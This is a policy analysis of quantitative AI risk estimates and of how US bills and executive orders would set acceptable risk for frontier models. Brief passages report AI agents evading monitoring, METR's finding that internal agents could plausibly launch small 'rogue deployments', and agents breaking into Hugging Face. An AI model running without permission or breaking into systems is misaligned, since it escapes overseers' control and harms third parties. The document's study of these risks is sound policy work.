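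Risk estimates depend mostly on expert judgment, because a test score doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier attempt at the method, notes that the US nuclear regulator also relies on expert estimates. Anterola and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, experts can at least consult decades of records on software flaws and breaches. For biological attacks, experts have very little history to draw on.

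### Cyberattacks

The most detailed estimates come from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and measured each risk as expected damage in dollars per year.

To estimate the risk from ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, researchers invited 43 experts, nine of whom took part. The experts gave a best guess and a range for each factor at several levels of AI ability, discussed their differences, and estimated again. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible risks.

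This takes weeks or months of experts' time, so for the other eight attacks the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. They compared these simulated experts with human ones on the ransomware model. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Whether a developer met a numerical limit could therefore depend on whether the regulator used human or simulated experts.

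In the models, AI from late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two. The researchers suspect the decreases are partly an error. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI estimate, which removed the high values that had pulled up the average. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Recorded losses can show that a cyber risk estimate is wrong, for example if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses barely increase. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, an expert survey from May and June 2026. The survey's median forecast for 2028 was $35 billion if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. But common fraud dominates these totals, so they are a poor check on estimates of rare attacks, such as one that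 blacks out a region.

### Biological attacks

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the chance that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors:

1. the number of people at each level of scientific training
2. the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share who could avoid being stopped
4. the share who would try in a given year
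5. the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does.

Without AI, Righetti puts the risk at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. The AI scenario assumes that a model enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps plan the attack. Without safeguards, the risk rises to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

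*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* covers a broader event, any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median forecast among 46 experts was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

In all three sets of estimates, AI multiplies the risk by five to seven. This agreement is fairly close, but it may only reflect assumptions the experts share. The historical record can't show whether the estimates are right either, because twenty years without an attack would be likely whether the true risk were 1% a year (an 82% chance) or 0.15% (97%).

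### Loss of control

Estimates are weakest for the risk that an AI system escapes human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly", because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will behave and how people will use them.

Forecasts of a wider kind of disaster also depend heavily on such assumptions. In the 2026 expert survey, the median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) for that period, the slow-progress estimate would be within the limit and the rapid-progress estimate would exceed it.

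Some researchers instead measure the conditions that would lead to loss of control. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), a model must have a harmful motive, the ability to cause harm and the ability to evade monitoring, all at once. The researchers scored models on 29 tasks and found that the scores reliably predicted how often each model failed in simulated scenarios. To turn these failure rates into a yearly risk, someone would also need to know how often similar situations arise in real use and how often people would intervene in time.

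Outside assessors have therefore given their conclusions in words. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the internal AI agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

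Such conclusions are informative, but nobody can check them against a numerical limit. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That might mean a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

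### Passing on the median and failing on the mean

Even a numerical estimate may not give a clear answer. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year and a developer's median estimate is 1 in 10,000, meaning it thinks the true risk is equally likely to be higher or lower. The developer appears to be ten times below the limit, but its 90% range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, which includes risks above the limit.

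Analysts often describe this kind of uncertainty with a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve when each step along the scale multiplies the risk by ten. Its mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ measures the width of the curve. Here σ is ln(100) ÷ 1.645, or about 2.8, so the mean is about 50 times the median, or 1 in 200. The model passes on its median and fails on its mean by a factor of five. (The curve gives a tiny weight to probabilities above 100%, which are impossible, but capping them only lowers the mean to about 1 in 250.)

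There is a good case for using the mean. If there is a 90% chance that a model is harmless and a 10% chance that it carries a 10% yearly risk, the overall chance of disaster is 1% a year, although the median risk is zero. In the lognormal example, the developer thinks the true risk has about a one-in-five chance of exceeding the limit, and those cases account for nearly all of the mean.

But the mean depends heavily on the top of the range, which experts know least about. If the developer narrowed its range to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the mean would fall to about 1 in 3,800 and the model would pass, although the median would not change. A rule based on the mean therefore rewards a developer for overstating its confidence. Using the median instead would let the developer ignore the worst cases. Regulators could apply the limit to the upper end of the range, but a developer could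 understate that just as easily.

In Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, a few very high values pulled the human experts' mean above the 75th percentile of their estimates. If Righetti's range for the AI scenario followed a lognormal curve, its mean would be about 2.5% a year, compared with the central estimate of 1.0%. A law that sets a limit has to specify which figure counts, because developers will otherwise choose one that meets the limit.

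### Whose models count as the baseline?

If Righetti's estimate of 0.15% a year is right, the risk before AI was already above the same limit of 1 in 1,000. That is a strong reason to limit marginal risk instead, but the size of the increase from AI depends on the baseline.

Suppose three companies each sell a model that can give the help described in Righetti's AI scenario, and together the models raise the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. Each company could argue that its own model adds almost no risk, because attackers would use one of the other two if it were withdrawn. All three would then pass a limit of 0.1 percentage points, although the models together add 0.85 points. Each would fail if its added risk were measured against a baseline without AI.

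A baseline that includes rivals also penalises the first company to release such a model. That company would be responsible for the whole 0.85 points, while a company that released one a month later would be responsible for almost nothing. Cautious developers could wait for a reckless one to release and then claim that the harm was already done.

Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing every model with attackers who make little or no use of AI. This also keeps the baseline from rising with each of a company's own releases. The baseline will become harder to estimate as AI spreads, because there will be fewer recent examples of what attackers can do without it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the total risk instead. A regulator would then have to decide how much of the total to attribute to each company.

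### Who should make the estimate?

A developer that cannot loosen its limit can still underestimate its risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the result they want while looking rigorous.

One proposed remedy is for a company to have different assessors estimate the probability of each stage of a biological attack, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. This would help less if the company chose all the assessors and they shared its optimism. If five assessors each lowered their estimate by 20%, the overall estimate, which multiplies the five together, would fall by about two-thirds.

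Koessler and colleagues also suggest outside assessors, and METR's work shows that these can find faults. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR read the company's case and some non-public material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

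Voluntary review has limits, though. In METR's assessment of the four companies, any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could redact non-public information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its judgments, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. If the law required review, companies could not withdraw, and some bills before Congress would have licensed private assessors do the reviews.

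*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of disaster scenarios written by other experts. An insurer that sells cover loses money if it sets the probability too low and loses customers if it sets it too high, so its incentives are more balanced than a developer's. But policies usually cap what the insurer pays, which gives the insurer less reason to worry about the largest disasters. Underwriters would also have no past claims to work from.

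A regulator could make its own estimate, but it would need the developers' help. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on how many people might attempt an attack. It would make sense for the developer to supply the test results, and for the regulator to supply the number of attackers and calculate the total.

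### Should a limit wait for better estimates?

The Frontier Model Forum doubts that risk limits are practical yet. In a 2025 brief, it argues that frontier AI lacks an accident record, may fail in new ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The Forum therefore regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise, but accepts that risk limits could offer a more direct basis for decisions "if and when" robust estimation methods exist.

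These doubts are well founded for loss of control and much weaker for cybercrime. But the Forum does not specify how good the estimates would have to be, so its members could keep setting their own limits indefinitely. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already choose a level of risk whenever they release a model, and that using a capability threshold only hides that choice. A company might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone obtains a biological weapon, whether or not it has calculated it.

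Experts made a similar point at the AI Action Summit in February 2025, where representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers. According to the OECD, some objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it, and others cautioned that precise probabilities can conceal value judgments.

Righetti's estimates illustrate Koessler and colleagues' middle course, in which a risk limit informs capability thresholds but doesn't determine them. Righetti estimates that if another 10% of graduates could make a virus and had help planning an attack, the yearly risk would rise by about 0.85 percentage points. If the risk rose in proportion, a limit of 0.1 points would allow only about another 1.2% of graduates. Righetti thinks about 1% of graduates could make a virus unaided, so testing the 10% threshold would take a trial of about 170 people, while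 testing the 1.2% threshold would take more than 3,000. A strict limit can therefore produce a capability threshold that is too expensive to test.

A regulator could also base its rules on how uncertain an estimate is. A developer could go ahead if even the top of its range was below the limit, and would have to stop if the median was above the limit. In between, it would need more safeguards, more tests or the regulator's consent. The model with a median of 1 in 10,000 and an upper end of 1 in 100 would fall into this middle group. Its developer could leave the group by collecting evidence that narrowed the range, but the regulator would have to check that the evidence justified the change.

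## What would the bills before the US Congress let the government decide?

Several bills in Congress would let the federal government stop a dangerous frontier model, but few would let it decide how much risk is acceptable. Based on descriptions by their sponsors and the press, none specifies a maximum probability of disaster. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, defines the limit in words that could permit a risk hundreds of times higher than Britain tolerates at a chemical plant.

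The FRONTIER Act has gone through three versions in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a much longer discussion draft in June under the name Great American AI Act. In July they introduced its core as a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Two competing proposals appeared in early December: a draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare both with the updated FRONTIER Act in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer.

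| Bill or draft | Who fixes the acceptable level | Who judges the developer | What can follow if it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Verifiers, by applying the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | Private verifiers that CAISI licenses | Penalties and court orders for breaking the draft's duties |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Congress, in words: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Private verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses | A published finding; an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
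| FRONTIER Act (November) | No binding federal standard | Private verifiers | The government can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act (December) | The government, through safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act (December) | The regulator, each time it grants or refuses a licence | Private verifiers, then the regulator | The developer cannot release the model |

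### What the July bill asks of each developer

The July bill sets developers' duties by their size. It defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it has done so. The developer chooses its own thresholds, much as it would under California's law.

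A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The June draft would have required every developer it classed as large to hire one, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

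Under the bill, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the spending, revenue and computing thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If a developer found a way to build a dangerous model cheaply, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### How much risk would the benefit test allow?

Under the July bill's test, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The natural way to apply it is to multiply probability by magnitude for both the benefits and the risk, then compare the results.

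Suppose a model has a 5% chance each year of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people, an average of 500 deaths a year. US agencies value a life at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety rules, so the expected loss is $6.5 billion a year. If the model's benefits are worth $200 billion a year, they are about 31 times larger, and the model passes. It would pass even if the 10,000 deaths were certain, because they would count as a loss of $130 billion.

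This model's chance of causing a disaster is 250 times the British limit for a major industrial site, and the disaster would kill 200 times as many people as that limit assumes. By the same calculation as before, Developer A's 1% yearly chance of 60 deaths would cost $7.8 million a year, which almost any commercially successful model could earn enough to cover.

The definition allows this reading, but a strict verifier would have some room to resist it. The mitigation must be adequate to "ensure" that benefits outweigh risk, which could mean even on pessimistic assumptions. If the verifier thought the chance of the attack might be as high as 50%, and the benefits as low as $50 billion, the expected loss would be $65 billion and the model would fail. "Outweigh" also doesn't have to mean a comparison in dollars, so a verifier could give extra weight to a disaster that kills thousands at once,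 as the Dutch guideline for hazardous sites does.

The definition favours the developer by comparing total benefit with total risk, so it doesn't require a safeguard merely because the safeguard is worth its cost. Developer A could leave out the $2 million safeguards that a British regulator would probably require, as long as its model's benefits exceeded the harm.

The comparison also includes harm only if a single incident could be large enough to meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe, but it includes benefits of every size and kind. It would count the time saved by a thousand office workers but not the harm from a thousand frauds that each ruined one family. The definition that contains this comparison leaves open whether national security counts as a benefit, and over what period to measure harms and benefits.

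Nor does it fix a baseline for benefits. If customers could switch to a rival model worth $190 billion to them, withdrawing a $200 billion model would cost society only $10 billion. A verifier that used the smaller figure would tolerate a twentieth of the risk. On the other side of the balance, the bill comes closer to fixing a baseline. It excludes information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse dangerous answers by showing that a competitor's model gives the same ones. (It might still try, because another clause covers only weapons assistance that is "not publicly available".)

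The test is much stricter for human extinction. At $13 million a life, 8 billion deaths would count as a loss of about $104,000 trillion, so a model worth $200 billion a year would pass only if its yearly extinction risk were below about one in 520,000. Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million is still about 190 times stricter. A verifier that put the risk at one in 1,000 would have to fail every model on the market, while one that judged the chance too small to be "material" could leave extinction out altogether. Since nobody can measure the risk, the choice of verifier could decide the result.

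Congress could avoid most of these outcomes by adding a ceiling on risk that applies whatever the benefits, as the US nuclear regulator's advisory committee did when it proposed a cost-benefit rule in 1980. A developer would then have to stay under the ceiling as well as pass the cost-benefit test, and the 5% model would fail however much money it made.

### Who would decide what the words mean?

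If Congress kept the definition as it stands, officials and verifiers would decide most of this through licensing. An organisation applying to become an IVO must send the Under Secretary a plan that sets out the benchmarks, measurements and methods it will use to judge developers, and explains how it will prescribe fixes and keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation in the models the IVO assesses. Expert panels on particular risks can advise on these decisions.

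The Under Secretary could therefore refuse a plan that would pass the 5% model. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, which might include a standard value for a life or a rule about which end of a range to use. It is less clear whether those requirements could include a numerical ceiling. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as narrow, and affected companies would probably challenge a ceiling in court.

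Without common rules, two licensed IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same model. One might multiply probabilities and count every dollar of revenue as a benefit, while the other might use pessimistic estimates and give large disasters extra weight. Each developer would choose and pay its own IVO.

An IVO could lose its licence for passing a deficient model, which gives it a reason to be strict. But what counts as deficient also depends on the meaning of "acceptable", and an IVO that passed a model with a 1% yearly risk of disaster would most likely see no disaster for decades. An IVO with careless methods would therefore usually lose its licence only if the Under Secretary examined those methods before anyone died.

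Supporters want this flexibility. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he favours a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The speed of change is a good reason not to write today's tests into law, but a weaker reason not to fix the tolerated likelihood of harm.

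### What happens to a developer that fails?

An IVO must report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturns an earlier finding. After a regular report, the developer has 14 days to describe the fixes it has made or intends to make. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether they are adequate, and the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

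The July bill does not require a developer to wait for an assessment before releasing a model, and it does not clearly require the developer to fix the problems an IVO finds. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or neglecting the required reports, but not for failing the benefit test or rejecting the recommended fixes. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but these are part of the regulations on licensing IVOs, so they may cover only the IVOs' own faults.

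Developer A could therefore receive a report that its model's risk outweighs its benefits, publish the summary, decline the fix and keep selling the model, apparently without penalty. Customers and journalists would see the finding, and anyone who later sought to restrict the model could use the IVO's reports as evidence. But unless the risk was imminent, the bill would give officials little power to act on those reports.

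A developer that broke its own published framework would face harsher consequences. The penalty would be up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, and state attorneys general who opted in could sue as well as the federal government. As in California, this would favour developers that promise less. The Under Secretary might be able to offset the effect by requiring every framework to include a promise to carry out the IVO's recommendations, so that breaking the promise would carry the penalty.

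### Emergency orders

The strongest power the July bill gives officials is over models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict such a model's development, release or internal use. The order would also cover modified copies and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

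The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to show adequate evidence.
3. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. It lasts 90 days.
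4. The Secretary can renew the final order any number of times, but needs a fresh finding each time.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A company earning more than $10 million a day from a model might accept the civil penalty, but the risk of prison would be more likely to deter its executives.

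Because the orders expire, a suspension cannot become permanent through neglect. But to keep one in place, the Secretary has to justify the same decision every three months, possibly against a company with better lawyers and much better data. If the danger came from a lasting feature of the model, such as skill at designing pathogens, the evidence would be the same each time.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, but the disaster does not have to be close. A model with a steady 1% yearly chance of causing 60 deaths arguably meets this definition on any day of the year. A court might reject that reading because the word "imminent" would add almost nothing, and because the section's title refers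 to emergencies.

The Secretary's finding does not depend on a model's benefits. An IVO could pass the 5% model because its benefits outweigh its risk, and the Secretary could suspend the same model the next day because the risk was imminent. The Secretary's decisions would set a second, unwritten risk tolerance. Other developers could get some idea of its level from published final orders, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders.

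The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would also prevent a later administration from using another law to impose a stricter limit for the same reason.

Emergency powers could be available quickly, but verification would take longer. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and assessments would become compulsory a year after the first IVO able to do them was licensed. Even if it was licensed as soon as the rules were ready, very large developers could go about 18 months without an assessment.

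Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, sought to add language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over the summer, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The July bill would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours. But a break-in that physically harmed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion would not itself count as a catastrophe under the bill, so the Secretary could act only by arguing that it revealed a risk of something much worse.

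### Government standards and licences

The SAFE AI Act would give the government a larger role than any other proposal Hashim and colleagues compare. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The government would set safety standards that models must meet, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to third parties.

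A government-set standard is not necessarily a risk tolerance. Suppose officials required a model to refuse all but one in 10,000 requests for help with a biological weapon. If 1,000 people a year each tried 20 differently worded requests, the model would answer an average of two a year, and the chance of at least one dangerous answer in a year would be about 86%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the standard could allow only one failure in about 2 million requests. Most dangerous answers would not lead to an attack, but officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept before they could choose a sensible pass mark. If they did not announce that decision, it would be difficult for anyone to challenge.

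The draft would also let CAISI require a company to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. CAISI could require specified levels of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues conclude would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The company would apparently write at least some of the bounds itself, so their effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject a loose one. A bound on speed would give officials time to evaluate each generation of models, but they would still have to judge which generation was too dangerous to release.

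Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem. The July version of FRONTIER has a similar delay before compulsory assessments begin, so replacing government evaluators with private verifiers would not obviously save time.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It relies on IVOs for the assessments, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A licence requirement corrects the weakness in July's FRONTIER Act, because a developer that ignored a bad assessment could not release the model. But if the regulator were short of staff, safe models would wait as long as dangerous ones, and officials would come under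 pressure to approve both.

Under a licence requirement, the regulator must choose an acceptable level of risk. Unless the law or the regulator stated that level first, the earliest approvals would set it, when the regulator had the least experience.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had earlier proposed requiring developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy evaluation programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As with SAFE's evaluators, the tests would restrain developers only if someone decided what result was bad enough to stop a release.

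### The draft that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's proposal would have given officials less power than any of these. The company circulated the confidential draft in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

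July's FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would have made the government persuade a judge while the model stayed in use. Anthropic's approach protects a company from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it makes the government prove a danger that the developer understands best. A model with a constant 1% yearly risk might never qualify as an imminent threat, in which case the developer would decide whether that risk was acceptable.

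Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress. It was also weaker than the aviation-style testing regime that Anthropic had proposed in June. When critics objected to the draft's effect on state laws, Anthropic said that the wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Its reply left unclear whether it still wanted the court test.

### Could the states still set a limit?

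Federal law can override state law (preemption). The effect on risk limits depends on which state laws Congress overrides. If it overrides state laws without setting a federal risk level, it could leave developers free to choose their own levels and prevent states from correcting them.

The June draft came close to this. It would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A state law forbidding developers to train a model above a certain level of risk would clearly fit that description. Trahan's office presented the draft as raising the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws to a national standard, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the same language could displace all three. The draft would have kept victims' ordinary rights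 to sue and state laws on how people use AI.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance as written. An advocacy group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also criticised the federal framework, saying that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

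The July bill narrowed the range of state laws it would override, but its preemption clause has no expiry date. States could not impose new duties on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the clause and to the bill's lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

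The text may let a state such as California forbid the release of any model with more than a one-in-5,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people, because that would not be a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A developer would argue that the limit conflicted with the federal benefit test. The state could also hardly enforce the limit. It could not require developers to disclose their risk estimates or let outsiders check them, so it would have no reliable way to find out who exceeded it.

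By December the politics had changed. Hashim and colleagues report that the November FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act all leave stronger state laws in place, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. If one of these bills passed in that form, New York could revive its ban on "unreasonable risk", or California could adopt a numerical risk tolerance. Since developers usually release the same model across the country, the strictest enforceable state limit would probably become the national one. Companies would then have a strong reason to ask Congress for a single federal figure.

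### Prospects

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December. The House referred the July bill to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but neither proposal had a scheduled vote (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A kill switch would let someone stop a model but would not determine when to use it. A ban would set the tolerated risk from superintelligence at zero, if the law could define superintelligence.

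Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly working on another bill, but in October *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a deal as a long way off. It also described fears among Democrats that Republicans would push through their own bill before the new Congress met.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Of the three proposals under discussion in December, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor. Obernolte was still talking to Trahan but had not formally joined the new version of their bill. President Trump, who has resisted slowing AI development, could veto any bill the next Congress passes, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

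## Is the US government already approving models without a published limit?

To some extent it is. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own, without publishing any limit that the models had exceeded. It has since set up a voluntary review with secret rules. Its other arrangements with developers are promises that the companies could abandon, which is well short of approval.

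### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, began as an AI safety institute. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the administration's restructuring of CAISI as part of a shift from safety to security. Developers can submit models to CAISI before release, and Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, reports that CAISI expanded its testing agreements in May 2026.

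These agreements are voluntary. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, that a company can withdraw at any time. Sexton also considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for reliable and systematic testing. CAISI can tell a developer what it found, but it cannot block a release, and it has not published a limit on the risk a model may pose.

The public now sees less of this work. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports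 that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official cited coordination problems.

The Associated Press said in November that staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Those concerns would matter less if the center had a published limit, because outsiders could then check its judgments against that limit.

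### The June order and its secret rules

In May, Trump shelved a draft order on frontier AI that Lawfare, a legal publication, called "about as mild an intervention" as a serious response to the risk could be. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Liu calls the first federal review framework for frontier models.

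The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to help protect critical infrastructure.

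A developer may also refuse. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release. It does not say what officials should do if they find a model too dangerous.

The threshold in the order is a capability threshold, so it determines which models officials examine, not how much risk they accept. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not reach it.

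On 4 August the administration presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. However, a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. A group of officials from across the administration would run the reviews. During a review, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model, which could reduce the risks from internal use.

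The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. A limit based on risk would probably treat these models more strictly, since the developer cannot withdraw them. Companies that release open models worry instead that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Approval could therefore help sell a model even though customers don't know what approval required.

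Groups that rarely agree criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants binding rules, said that a rulebook known only to tech companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears excessive regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Londoño (2026) objected for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*.

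### The export restrictions on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. It sent a directive under export control law requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said this covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own employees (CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026)).

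Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied with the directive, although the directive did not require a general shutdown. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities has few other ways to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

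Anthropic could not refuse, although it could have refused a review under the June order. The order's statement about licensing did not help the company, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises. Whether export control law allows the government to go this far is a separate question.

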